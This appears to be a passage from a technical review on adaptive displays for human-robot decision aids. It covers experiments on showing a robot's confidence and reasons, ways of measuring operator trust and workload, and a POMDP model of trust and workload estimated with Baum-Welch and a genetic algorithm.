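A machine that is choosing among several possibilities can display its best guess or the probability of each. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared the two in shared control, where a person and a machine steer together. Twenty-five people used a joystick to move a robot arm while the robot guessed which object they were reaching for. The robot blended their commands with its own:

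u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's command, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, increases with the robot's confidence in its guess. A confident wrong guess therefore pulls the arm the wrong way, and without a display the person has to infer the mistake from the arm's movement.

The sparse visual display put a box around the object the robot had guessed. The rich one put a box around every candidate, with a label, a percentage and a colour between red and green. One spoken version named the guess whenever it changed, and another read out the percentage for each candidate above 40%. The robot guessed and steered the same way in every version.

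Feedback helped the robot's guess match the person's goal and reduced the corrections people had to make. Showing all the probabilities did not consistently improve the match or raise trust further, probably because people already know what they are reaching for. A box around the wrong object shows them the mistake at once, and percentages on the other objects do little to help them correct it. Operators judging a recommendation can rarely check it so easily, because they don't know the right answer in advance.

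The display participants preferred depended on the task. When they put groceries on two shelves, 52% liked the rich visual display best and 24% the sparse one. When they sorted recycling from a cluttered table, 16% preferred the rich display and 48% the sparse one, perhaps because boxes and percentages on every object were too much on a crowded screen. Nobody liked the rich spoken display best for shelving, and two of the 25 participants (8%) did for sorting, perhaps because people can glance at a number but have to wait for a spoken list to finish. People may not perform best with the display they prefer.

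### Details the operator can't interpret

Adding a true and relevant detail can make decisions worse, as the age of a hazard report did in the convoy experiment. Wright and colleagues gave each of 60 people 18 recommendations to change route. Six were wrong given messages from the commander, such as a report that a hazard had cleared. People who saw only the recommendations accepted an average of 3.25 of the six. Those who also saw the reason for each recommendation, such as a possible roadside bomb, accepted 1.14. Those who saw both the reason and the age of the hazard report accepted 2.65.

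Wright and colleagues conclude that the age made the advice ambiguous and that people responded by deferring to the aid, a form of complacency. The ambiguity is their interpretation, because the experiment did not measure whether participants found the age confusing. Six of the 12 people who made no mistakes had seen the age, so some participants evidently coped with it.

A designer who relied on users' ratings would have chosen the wrong display. Participants who saw the reason without the age caught the most errors, but they rated the aid less usable than either of the other groups did. They also trusted it less than the group that saw the age (54.4 against 61.6, on a scale from 12 to 84). People who check an aid closely may well like it less.

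Participants who saw the age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw the reason alone, but the differences did not meet the stricter statistical threshold the researchers set because they were testing six aspects of workload at once. Lower reported workload can mean that the display has made some of the operator's work unnecessary, or that the operator is skipping work that still needs doing. To tell which, a designer needs to know how often operators reject wrong advice.

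In a second experiment, participants could see hazards on the alternative route as well as the original one. The aid's reasons then had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. The value of a reason seems to depend on what the operator can already see.

### Explaining in advance and explaining surprises

Designers can explain an aid to operators in advance, so that they don't have to read the explanation while making a decision. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand that the ship-steering aid took three things into account: the distance between the ships, the size of the detour and the collision rules. The rules normally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. People who know that the aid considers these rules might be more willing to follow it when it recommends turning left.

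The students followed 61% of the correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues present this as a rise from 48% in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules. Elsewhere they give the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean no rise, although the two figures may cover different trials. They also changed the aid's algorithm along with the instructions, and no group used the new aid without the explanation. They report an improvement in safety in one place and no improvement in another. Explaining the aid in advance is attractive because it requires no reading during the task, but this study is weak evidence that it works.

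Explanations during the task may be most useful when a machine does something unexpected. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, had 82 people follow a robot through a virtual military mission. Participants had learned beforehand that the route crossed a bridge, but partway through the robot turned off towards a riverbed. Half heard no explanation, while the others heard a synthetic voice explain that the river had dried up and the new route was faster.

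Participants' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell after the silent turn and held steady after the explained one, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The explanation did not change reported workload or accuracy on a second task, counting barrels along the way.

Only the explaining robot spoke, so its voice alone may have had an effect. However, its routine spoken updates during a practice mission that went to plan did not raise trust. Kox and colleagues think people did not need the updates because a demonstration had already shown them what to expect. A designer might therefore describe the plan beforehand and interrupt the operator only to explain departures from it.

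Trust can be stable without being calibrated. The shortcut failed for about half of the participants because quicksand blocked the riverbed. The robot gave the same explanation whether or not the shortcut worked, so the explanation could not help anyone tell a good detour from a bad one. Participants also had to follow the robot. Before using such explanations in a decision aid, a designer would need to know whether they lead operators to accept bad changes of plan as well as good ones.

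### Three displays for one recommendation

Suppose the convoy aid recommends leaving the main road because of a report, one hour old, of a possible roadside bomb. Twenty minutes ago the commander sent a message that the road was clear, so the operator should reject the advice. The three displays that Wright and colleagues tested would look roughly like this:

| Display | Question the operator can answer | Reading needed to check the advice |
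|---|---|---|
| "Change route" | What does the aid advise? | Every hazard marked nearby and every recent message |
| "Change route: possible roadside bomb" | Is the aid's reason still true? | The latest message about the bomb |
| "Change route: possible roadside bomb, reported 1 hour ago" | How old is the aid's evidence, and has newer information replaced it? | The latest message about the bomb, and when it arrived |

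The recommendation alone is the quickest form to read but takes the longest to check. Naming the bomb adds three words and removes most of the searching. Adding the report's age gives the operator two times to compare, even though the commander's message already settles the matter. An operator who thinks a one-hour-old report is recent enough to trust may not look for the message.

The experiment's averages allow a rough estimate of how much time each display saves. Participants wrongly rejected about one of the 12 right recommendations with every display, so nearly all of the benefit comes from catching wrong advice. If accepting a wrong route wastes 60 seconds and rejecting a right one wastes 10, naming the reason saves about 6.9 seconds per recommendation. Adding the age cuts that saving by 4.8 seconds, to about 2.1. Average decision times did not differ reliably between the bare recommendation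 (7.6 seconds), the recommendation with the reason (7.5 seconds) and the recommendation with both the reason and the age (8.1 seconds).

A designer who wanted to keep the age on the display could list the bomb report and the commander's message together in order of arrival, so that the operator sees that the all-clear came later without having to compare their ages.

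## Measuring trust and workload while the operator works

A researcher comparing two fixed displays can question each operator once per display, but a display that adapts during the task needs new estimates of trust and workload after almost every decision. Operators can report both directly in questionnaires, but answering them interrupts the work. Behaviour and bodily signals can be recorded continuously, but the designer has to infer trust or workload from them, and other causes can produce the same data.

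| Measure | How often it is available | What it interrupts | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Usually once per session; a single question can follow each decision | The task, while the operator answers | Ratings may not follow the aid's reliability |
| NASA-TLX | Usually once per condition | The task, while the operator answers | It records how the work felt, averaged over a long period |
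| Compliance | At every recommendation | Nothing | Operators agree for reasons other than trust |
| Response time | At every decision | Nothing | Reading, checking, strain and distraction all slow people down |
| Secondary task | Every few seconds | Some of the operator's attention | It adds to the workload it measures |
| Physiological signals | Continuously, usually averaged over several seconds | Nothing, once the sensors are on | Accuracy falls with new people and new tasks |

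### Questionnaires

Researchers ask about trust at very different intervals. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, 2025) had 51 people supervise simulated search robots and gave them a 14-question trust scale before each session. Guo, Fan and colleagues (*PPTP*, 2025) had 30 people take turns with a robot arm stacking blocks and asked about trust after every block.

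Williams and colleagues warn that frequent or taxing questions can disrupt the interaction. They propose recording a new value only when trust has moved more than a set amount from the last recorded value. This reduces the number of questions, but either the operator must notice and report the change or a model must predict it.

Trust is an attitude, and people's ratings of it can miss changes that show up in their behaviour. In the experiment reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the aid became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Participants' dependence on its advice rose and fell accordingly, but their trust ratings did not change. Participants had to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, which may have led them to judge the aid against their own first answer.

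Asking for a rating after each decision at least ties it to a particular moment. The first experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this approach to test whether the trust a person reports after one problem predicts whether they will switch to the AI's answer on the next, something a single rating at the end of a session can't show.

For workload, the standard questionnaire is the NASA-TLX. It has six scales, each running from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The overall score is:

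W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Here r is the rating on each scale and w is the number of times the person chose that scale in the 15 comparisons. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings.

The performance scale can complicate comparing displays, because people who think they did well get a lower workload score. If a new display improves people's rating of their own performance by 30 points and changes nothing else, the simple average falls by 5 points, about as much as Gegoff and colleagues found with their fuller display. Designers should look at the separate scales, especially mental demand and effort, before concluding that a display has made the work easier.

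Matthews (2019) raises the more basic concern that workload ratings may describe how operators see themselves and be only loosely related to their brain activity or how they process the task. The ratings are also too infrequent for an adaptive display. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) recorded skin conductance 128 times a second but gave the NASA-TLX only once after each condition, so the ratings can't show which decisions within a condition were hard.

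### Compliance

Operators have to accept or reject advice anyway, so measuring compliance adds no work for them. Akash and colleagues use compliance as their only evidence of trust during the task. They cite earlier studies in which trust and compliance followed similar patterns as a system's accuracy varied.

The link between one person's trust and that person's compliance is looser. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiments with a ship-steering aid, the correlation was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Squaring these correlations shows that trust accounted for between 20% and 45% of the variation in compliance. They also discuss a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation between trust and compliance across studies. Changes in an aid's reliability also affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected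 dependence.

People depend on aids for reasons other than trust. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that a high workload may increase compliance without changing trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they doubted AI answers because of invented facts and weak mathematics, but they still relied on AI heavily, partly because they faced social barriers to asking human experts.

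In the Purdue task, a participant may also comply with the robot to save time. Suppose they think the robot is guessing, so that its report of gunmen leaves the chance of gunmen at 50%. Light armour would take 13 seconds on average and heavy armour takes 7, so the participant should comply by wearing heavy armour even if they don't trust the robot at all.

The same penalties can make a well-informed participant look distrustful. Someone who knows that the robot is right 70% of the time saves time by accepting every recommendation of heavy armour and refusing every recommendation of light armour, without ever changing their opinion of the robot.

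In Akash and colleagues' fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot about 98% of the time and people with low trust disagree more than 99% of the time, so a single choice nearly settles the estimate. If an operator accepts some recommendations and rejects others, the model's estimate of trust will probably keep rising and falling. The researchers describe participants' readiness to accept heavy armour both as over-trust and as conservative behaviour, and compliance alone can't show which it was.

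It helps to measure agreement separately for each kind of advice. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* gives one rate for how often screeners agreed when the aid reported a target and another for when it reported none. In the Purdue task, accepting advice to wear light armour is the better evidence of trust, because the participant risks a 20-second delay.

Agreement is also a poor measure of trust when the operator would have made the same choice without the aid. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants agreed with 87% of all recommendations but only 71% of the wrong ones, so they weren't agreeing blindly. Showing a reason raised their trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but had no reliable effect on compliance. Agreement with wrong advice is more informative than overall agreement, but a controller can't use it during real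 work because it can't identify which advice is wrong.

Asking operators for a decision before and after the advice shows whether the aid changed their minds. But it doubles the number of responses and may alter how people regard the advice, so it is more suitable for experiments than for everyday use.

### Response time and its distribution

Response times are skewed to the right. An operator needs some minimum time to see the report and press a key, but there is no similar limit on how long a decision can take. Most responses therefore fall within a fairly narrow range, while a few take much longer. A normal curve fits such data badly because it is symmetrical.

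Akash and colleagues use the ex-Gaussian distribution instead. It describes the sum of two independent random times, one drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the other from an exponential distribution with mean τ. The exponential part produces the long right-hand tail. Some researchers have interpreted the exponential part as the time spent deciding and the normal part as everything else, but Akash and colleagues say that this interpretation remains unproven.

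The standard density at a response time of x seconds is:

f(x) = 1/(2τ) × exp[σ²/(2τ²) − (x − μ)/τ] × erfc[(σ²/τ − (x − μ)) / (√2·σ)]

The complementary error function, erfc, is close to 0 for large positive numbers and close to 2 for large negative ones. It makes the curve drop at very short response times.

The expression inside erfc in the Purdue article lacks the divisor √2·σ, probably because of a misprint. Without the divisor, the shape of the curve would depend on whether the times were in seconds or milliseconds, and the two fitted curves would cross near 1.24 seconds instead of the 1.19 seconds the article reports.

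The fitted values, in seconds, are:

| Workload | μ | σ | τ | Mean response time (μ + τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2701 | 0.2964 | 0.4325 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.7184 | 0.2689 | 2.2502 | 2.97 |

The mean is μ + τ because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Most of the difference between the two means comes from τ. High workload is therefore associated mainly with more long pauses, and to a lesser extent with a delay in every response. Half of the high-workload responses take less than about 2.3 seconds, but the long tail pulls the mean up to 2.97 seconds.

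A response time of 1.19 seconds is not evidence for either low or high workload, because the formula gives it a density of about 0.35 in both states. Faster responses favour low workload and slower ones favour high workload.

Suppose an operator takes 3 seconds. The density is 0.1624 for high workload and 0.0053 for low workload, so the response is about 31 times as likely under high workload. If the two states seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

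P(high workload | 3 seconds) = (0.5 × 0.1624) / (0.5 × 0.1624 + 0.5 × 0.0053) ≈ 0.97

If the chance of high workload had been only 10% beforehand, the same response would raise it to about 77%.

Response times closer to 1.19 seconds, where the fitted curves cross, are much weaker evidence of workload. The curves put about 15% of low-workload responses above that time and about 19% of high-workload responses below it. Even if the model were exactly right, using 1.19 seconds as the cutoff would misclassify about one in six single responses.

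The model is also unlikely to be exactly right, because about 5% of the low-workload curve lies below zero seconds and response times can't be negative. The curve's mean of 0.70 seconds leaves little time to study seven thermal images, so some of these fast responses may have come from people who had stopped reading rather than people who found the display easy to use.

### What a slow response means

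The 97% in the example is the probability that a response came from the slower of two distributions. Calling that distribution "high workload" is a further inference, which Akash and colleagues support with studies linking workload to response time. In one of these studies, vibration slowed people's reactions and raised their NASA-TLX scores, but slowing down under physical stress is different from slowing down because there is more information on the screen.

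An operator may take longer because there is more to read, even if the reading is easy. This probably happened in Stowers and colleagues' base-defence experiment. A researcher measuring only response times there would have concluded that the fuller displays increased workload, but participants' own ratings showed no significant rise.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, treats the time between an alert and the operator's response as a sign of trust. An operator who responds quickly is probably willing to accept the advice as it stands, while one who responds slowly may want to check it first. This conflicts with the Purdue model, in which trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time.

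Distraction may also explain slow responses, particularly in online experiments. Akash and colleagues removed 25 of their 221 participants because each had at least one response longer than about 40 seconds, which suggested that they were not paying attention. A shorter lapse of 10 or 20 seconds would have stayed in the data and counted as evidence of high workload.

If an operator slows down to examine the thermal images and the adaptive display's controller wrongly infers overload, it may remove the images while the operator is using them to catch an error.

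### Secondary tasks

A secondary task measures how much attention the main task leaves free. In the peripheral detection task, which researchers have used with drivers, a person presses a button whenever a light appears at the edge of their vision. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking up most of their attention. The light is equally simple each time, so a slower response can't be due to the light taking longer to read.

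Akash and colleagues support their use of response times by citing the peripheral task's sensitivity to workload. That task times responses to a separate, constant signal, but they time the main decision, which includes reading the display. The task is therefore weaker evidence for timing the decision than for timing a separate signal, which it supports well.

Secondary tasks can provide a measurement every few seconds, but they add to the operator's work. If the work already involves several tasks, the designer may be able to use one of them instead. NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulation of such work, has people track a target, watch gauges and alarm lights, manage fuel and answer radio messages. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, score the gauge task by the share of failures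 people notice, their false alarms and their response time. Worse scores when the main display becomes more detailed would suggest that the display is drawing attention away from the gauges.

People differ in how they handle several tasks at once, so the same performance score can reflect different workloads in different operators. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), researchers trained models on data from 71 people and tested them on the 72nd, repeating this for every participant. Models that used task performance classified the new person's workload with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each workload level) of 51%. Adding facial movements raised this to 53% at best. A designer would do better to compare each operator with their own earlier performance than with a general standard.

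### Physiological signals

Sensors can monitor an operator continuously without requiring a response. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes, usually on the scalp. Skin conductance rises with sweating. Heart rate and pupil size also change with mental effort, but each of these signals responds to other things too, such as stress, movement or screen brightness.

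*Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) reviewed 27 systems that sensed a person's mental state and responded to it. Reported accuracy ranged from 82% to 96% when researchers trained and tested a model on the same person. Most of the studies that reported accuracy also tested the model on the data used to run the system, which may have inflated the results.

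Accuracy is lower when the model was not trained on data from the person being tested. In *Synheart Capacity* (2026), researchers trained a model on wearable-sensor signals from 20 people and tested it on a 21st, repeating this until each person had been tested. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.71 for stress and effort, where guessing would score 0.50. For stress, individual results ranged from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.98.

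*ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) attributes this problem in EEG to stable differences in brain activity between people. A model can learn to use these differences as shortcuts instead of learning what changes with workload, and the shortcuts fail on a new person. Calibrating the system for each operator is a practical remedy, but *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* notes that EEG may need recalibrating so often that it becomes hard to use at work.

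Changing the task can also make workload measures less accurate. In *REVELIO* (2025), pupil size distinguished high from low load with a score of 0.80 on a memory task. In driving it scored only 0.65, and eye movements did better (0.78). The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen high-load sample above a low-load one, so guessing gives 0.50. Models trained on one kind of task did worse on others. A designer can't assume that a sensor validated in a driving simulator will work for someone reading a robot's report.

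Combining signals can improve accuracy. The systematic review describes a construction study in which EEG alone reached 72% accuracy, pulse and skin conductance together reached 60%, and all three reached 86%. However, every extra sensor takes time to fit and can fail. Kulkarni and Kuber report that a trained technician needs 15 to 30 minutes to prepare research-grade EEG. Simpler devices are easier to wear but often have poorer contact with the skin. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* reports accuracy above 70% in telling low from high workload, but during arithmetic and finger tapping, which are much simpler tasks than judging advice.

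These signals also take longer to produce an estimate than their sampling rates suggest. In the 27 studies that Kulkarni and Kuber reviewed, the EEG systems analysed data in stretches of half a second to 30 seconds. Only a third of the studies reported the system's delay, which ranged from 15 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds. In the Purdue task, the average low-workload response takes 0.70 seconds, so the operator may decide before the system updates its estimate.

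Sensing trust is harder to validate than sensing workload. Guo and colleagues classified trust as low, medium or high with 81% accuracy by combining heart, skin and muscle signals with a measure of block-building performance. Skin conductance alone reached 77%, and the performance measure alone reached 73%. But trust and NASA-TLX scores both rose as the task became harder, so the model may have predicted trust from workload or difficulty. A better test would vary the robot's reliability while keeping the task equally hard.

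It is also unclear which measure of workload the sensors should be checked against. The correlation between *REVELIO*'s estimates and NASA-TLX ratings was 0.45 on a memory task and 0.29 in a video game, and the correlation with reaction time was 0.23. The weak agreement could mean that the sensors are inaccurate, that the ratings are, or that the three measures capture different parts of workload.

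### Telling the explanations apart

To find out why operators slow down, a designer can combine response times with a secondary task, a record of where operators look, and trials on which the advice is known to be wrong. Each explanation would probably produce a different pattern:

| Reason for slow responses | When they occur | Secondary task | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More to read | On most trials with the fuller display | Slower only during reading | May not change |
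| Careful checking | Mostly when the advice is doubtful or a mistake would be costly | Slower during the check | More |
| Strain | More often as demands build up | Slower throughout | The same or less |
| Distraction | At irregular times, with the operator looking elsewhere | Slow or missed | Less |

The secondary task can't separate checking from strain by itself, because checking takes effort too. Researchers also need to measure whether the operator rejects wrong advice, which shows whether the effort was useful. Eye tracking also provides evidence about trust. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes less monitoring as one way drivers rely on a system they trust. An operator who accepts advice without looking at the evidence is relying on the aid more than one who checks first.

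To test whether people comply because the safe option adds little time, an experiment must change how much time each mistake wastes. In the Purdue task, wrongly choosing light armour wastes 16 seconds and wrongly choosing heavy armour wastes 4. Cutting the recovery time after an injury from 20 seconds to 8 would make both mistakes waste 4 seconds. A participant who believed the robot was 70% reliable should then accept both kinds of recommendation.

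An experimenter could run both versions with the same robot and, after a random fifth of the recommendations, ask how likely the advice was to be right. If participants accepted light armour more often in the version with the shorter recovery but rated the advice as equally likely to be right, their compliance would have changed because of the costs, not trust. A second question about mental effort would help interpret the response times on those trials.

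Few operators would tolerate all of these measures in daily work, but a designer needs them only while developing the display. If the measures show that slow responses usually mean careful checking, the finished controller should not show less information just because an operator responds slowly.

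## Building the model and estimating it from experiments

A controller that varies a display has to predict how each display would change the operator's behaviour, and average results from fixed displays aren't enough. Suppose operators with a detailed display accept 70% of an aid's advice on average. Some may reject only the recommendations that look wrong, while others accept everything until the aid makes a mistake and then refuse its advice for the next few trials. To respond to that difference, a controller needs a dynamic model, which describes how trust and workload change from one decision to the next. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) notes that most studies of what affects trust in automation give only a snapshot of it, so a designer will usually need new data to build such a model.

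### The main kinds of model

| Kind of model | What it describes | Main drawback for an adaptive display |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | How trust varies with conditions such as the aid's reliability | Leaves out change over time |
| Linear difference equation | The next value of trust, given its present value and an input | Needs an extra rule to turn trust into a yes-or-no choice |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | The probability of each level of trust, given the machine's performance and the person's behaviour | Needs a lot of data |
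| Hidden Markov model | Movement between hidden states that affect behaviour | Leaves out the machine's actions |
| Markov decision process | How the machine's actions move a person between states | Treats the states as visible |
| Partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) | How the machine's actions move a person between hidden states | Needs a lot of data |

Lee and Moray built an early dynamic model in 1992 from an experiment with a simulated pasteurization plant. Their equation predicted an operator's trust from the operator's previous trust, the plant's performance and any faults. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, use a simpler equation for people in a driving simulator whose car could drive itself:

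T(k + 1) = aT(k) + b·d(k) + c

Here T(k) is trust at second k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constants a, b and c differ from driver to driver. With the invented values a = 0.9, b = −0.04 and c = 0.07, a driver's trust is steady at 0.70 on ordinary roads. In a construction zone, their trust falls to 0.66 after one second and 0.62 after two, and eventually settles at 0.30. A value of a closer to 1 would make the change slower.

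Jeevanandam and Jain use equations of the same form for workload and perceived risk. They assume people use the automation when their trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or when their perceived risk is below a personal threshold. Twelve numbers describe each driver, few enough to estimate from about eight minutes of driving. The model fitted several of the 16 participants well, but the researchers judged it on the same drives they had used to fit it.

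A single linear equation treats trust as responding in the same way to good and bad performance. Williams and colleagues use one set of constants when the robots perform well and another when they perform badly, so their model can represent trust that is lost quickly and gained slowly.

Probabilistic models allow for people who behave differently in the same circumstances. OPTIMo, a dynamic Bayesian network that Xu and Dudek published in 2015, estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot while the two work together. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) extends a hidden Markov model to include inputs. In this model, trust is either high or low and depends on its previous level, the person's last choice, whether the robot's delivery succeeded and how the robot responded if it failed.

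A POMDP also combines hidden states with inputs, and adds a reward that a controller can use to choose its actions. The designer chooses the number of states. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) represented trust on a seven-point scale for a robot that helps clear a table. A model that allows every possible move between seven levels has 42 free probabilities, compared with two for a model with only high and low trust.

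Jeevanandam and Jain list seven earlier models that link people's mental states to their use of automation. Three are linear equations, one is a linear equation with random variation, one is a dynamic Bayesian network and two are POMDPs. Only one of the seven, a POMDP from the Purdue group, includes workload as well as trust, so a designer who wants to control both has few models to build on.

### The states, actions and observations of the Purdue model

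Akash and colleagues chose a POMDP for the reconnaissance task because the controller can't measure trust or workload directly and its displays may affect both. Their model has two levels of trust and two of workload, which makes four combinations.

In a POMDP, an action is whatever the machine does that might change the hidden states. Akash and colleagues define it as a combination of three things:

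- the recommendation, which is light or heavy armour;
- the last experience, which records whether the robot's previous recommendation was right or wrong;
- the display, which has low, medium or high transparency.

That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 actions. The controller can choose only the display, because the recommendation depends on what the robot detects and the last experience has already happened.

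On each trial, the robot presents its recommendation, and the participant's trust and workload may change before the participant accepts or rejects the advice. A display can therefore affect the current decision as well as later ones. The model's two observations are compliance and response time.

The model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so it treats an operator who has just seen ten correct recommendations the same as one who has seen only one, provided that both have high trust. Its definition of experience also requires the robot to receive feedback on whether its advice was right before it gives more. In the search task, this feedback comes when participants enter the building, but a medical aid might have to wait weeks for it. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*,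 address such cases with a ten-predictor model, in which many of the predictors describe delayed feedback. They fitted it to 53 people's trust ratings from trials spread over several weeks.

### Treating trust and workload as independent

Akash and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. They assume that, for a given action, trust and workload change independently of each other. They also assume that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time. In symbols:

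P(T′, W′ | T, W, a) = P(T′ | T, a) × P(W′ | W, a)

P(C, R | T, W) = P(C | T) × P(R | W)

T and W are the current levels of trust and workload, T′ and W′ are the next levels, and a is the action. C is compliance and R is response time.

These assumptions reduce the number of transition probabilities to estimate from 144 to 48. Without them, each of the 12 actions needs a table of probabilities for moving between the four combined states of trust and workload. Each of the table's four rows must add up to 1, so it has three free entries, which makes 12 per action. With independence, each action needs only two free probabilities for trust and two for workload. The starting probabilities and the link between states and behaviour add another ten numbers.

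The assumptions also let the researchers estimate the trust and workload models separately, but rule out some plausible behaviour. For example, an overloaded operator might accept advice because checking it takes too much effort. That acceptance would count as evidence of high trust, because nothing else in the model can explain it.

A compromise is to let the next levels of trust and workload each depend on the present levels of both. This takes 96 free transition probabilities. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) models trust and workload as coupled in partly automated driving. Jeevanandam and Jain leave the coupling out, citing earlier work that found it weak. A designer can choose between the versions for a particular task by checking which better predicts the behaviour of new participants.

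More seriously, the model has no variable for whether the current recommendation is right. For a given recommendation, display and history, it predicts the same chance of acceptance whether the advice is right or wrong. It can therefore represent an operator's general readiness to agree, but not the ability to tell good advice from bad. Improving that ability is the main benefit a designer would expect from thermal images.

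The experimenter knows which recommendations were wrong, so one could use the training data to fit a version of the model in which agreement depends on both the display and whether the advice was correct. The correctness of a new recommendation would be unknown when the controller is running, but the controller could average over the two possibilities using the robot's known reliability.

### The data

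Akash and colleagues kept 196 of their 221 participants, which gave them 588 missions and 8,820 decisions. They pooled these data to estimate a single model of the general population, treating each mission as a separate sequence.

The 12 actions have unequal numbers of decisions because the robot was right 70% of the time. Each action has roughly 1,030 decisions if it includes a correct last recommendation and roughly 440 if it includes a wrong one. The estimates also depend on how often participants were in each state. If participants had low trust before a fifth of those 440 decisions, only about 90 would show how that action affects people with low trust. Even if the researchers could see trust directly, a probability estimated at 50% from 90 independent decisions would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

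### Estimating the trust model

The trust model's probabilities would be easy to estimate if someone had recorded each participant's trust on every trial. The researcher would simply count how often people moved from high to low trust under each action. Because trust is hidden, Akash and colleagues used an extended version of the Baum-Welch algorithm, which replaces these counts with expected counts. The standard steps, adapted to a model with actions, are:

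1. Choose trial values for the starting probabilities, the transition probabilities and the emission probabilities (the chances of agreement at each level of trust).
2. Work forwards through each mission. At each trial, use the transition probabilities for that action to predict the new level of trust, then give more weight to the level that makes the participant's choice more likely.
3. Work backwards from the last trial, calculating how likely each level of trust makes the choices that came later.
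4. Combine the two calculations to find the probability that the participant was at each level, and made each possible move, on every trial.
5. Add up these probabilities and use the totals to calculate new transition, emission and starting probabilities.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the data's likelihood, meaning the probability of all the observed choices under the model, stops rising noticeably.

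The forward calculation for level j at trial t is:

F(t, j) = P(choice at t | j) × Σ F(t − 1, i) × P(j | i, action at t)

The sum runs over both possible previous levels i. A controller can use the same calculation during the task to update its estimate of the operator's trust. The backward calculation uses later choices, so it can only be done afterwards. For instance, it helps show whether a rejection was a lapse by someone with high trust or the start of a run of rejections.

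Suppose that one action occurs on three trials. Steps 2 to 4 give chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 that the participant began each trial with high trust, and chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 that the participant moved from high to low trust. The expected number of trials that began with high trust is 1.6, and the expected number of moves from high to low trust is 0.6. The new estimate of the chance of losing trust under that action is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%.

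An ordinary hidden Markov model has one transition table, but the trust model needs 12. The estimation procedure therefore changes in step 5, where each trial contributes only to the table for the action that occurred on that trial.

The algorithm finds two states with different rates of agreement, and the researchers themselves label the one with more agreement "high trust". Repeating the algorithm's steps never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at estimates that are better than any nearby values, even when much better ones exist elsewhere.

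### Estimating the workload model

Response times are continuous and follow the skewed ex-Gaussian distribution. The Baum-Welch algorithm relies on simple formulas for updating the emission probabilities, and no such formulas exist for this distribution. Akash and colleagues judged Baum-Welch infeasible for the workload model and used a genetic algorithm instead.

A genetic algorithm starts with many candidate sets of values. For the workload model, each set contains 24 transition probabilities, one starting probability and three numbers for each of the two response-time curves. The program scores each set by how likely it makes the observed response times, keeps the better ones, and makes new sets by mixing and slightly changing them. It repeats this until the best score stops improving. The method works for almost any distribution, but it can be slow and may miss the best set.

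A designer could instead keep most of Baum-Welch. Its expected counts can be used to estimate the transition probabilities whatever the distribution of response times, so only the six numbers that describe the curves have to be found by numerical search. Comparing the two methods' results would be a useful check on both.

### What the estimates were

| | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a mission low | 12.86% | 30.97% |
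| Chance of starting a mission high | 87.14% | 69.03% |
| Behaviour when low | Rejects 99.71% of advice | Responds in 0.70 seconds on average |
| Behaviour when high | Accepts 97.87% of advice | Responds in 2.97 seconds on average |

Akash and colleagues link the high initial trust to evidence that people now tend to trust automation they have never used. They attribute the high initial workload to participants' need to get used to the system. But all participants had completed a six-trial tutorial, and two-thirds of the missions were a participant's second or third. The starting probabilities therefore describe the average start of a mission rather than a newcomer's first encounter with the robot. A designer interested in newcomers should estimate these probabilities separately for the first mission.

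The transition probabilities depended on the display in different ways for different states:

| Present state | Effect of the display on the next state | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | High transparency was the most likely to lower trust | Heavy armour recommended after a wrong recommendation |
| Low trust | Low transparency was the least likely to raise trust | Heavy armour recommended after a wrong recommendation |
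| Low workload | More transparent displays were more likely to raise workload | Heavy armour recommended after a wrong recommendation |
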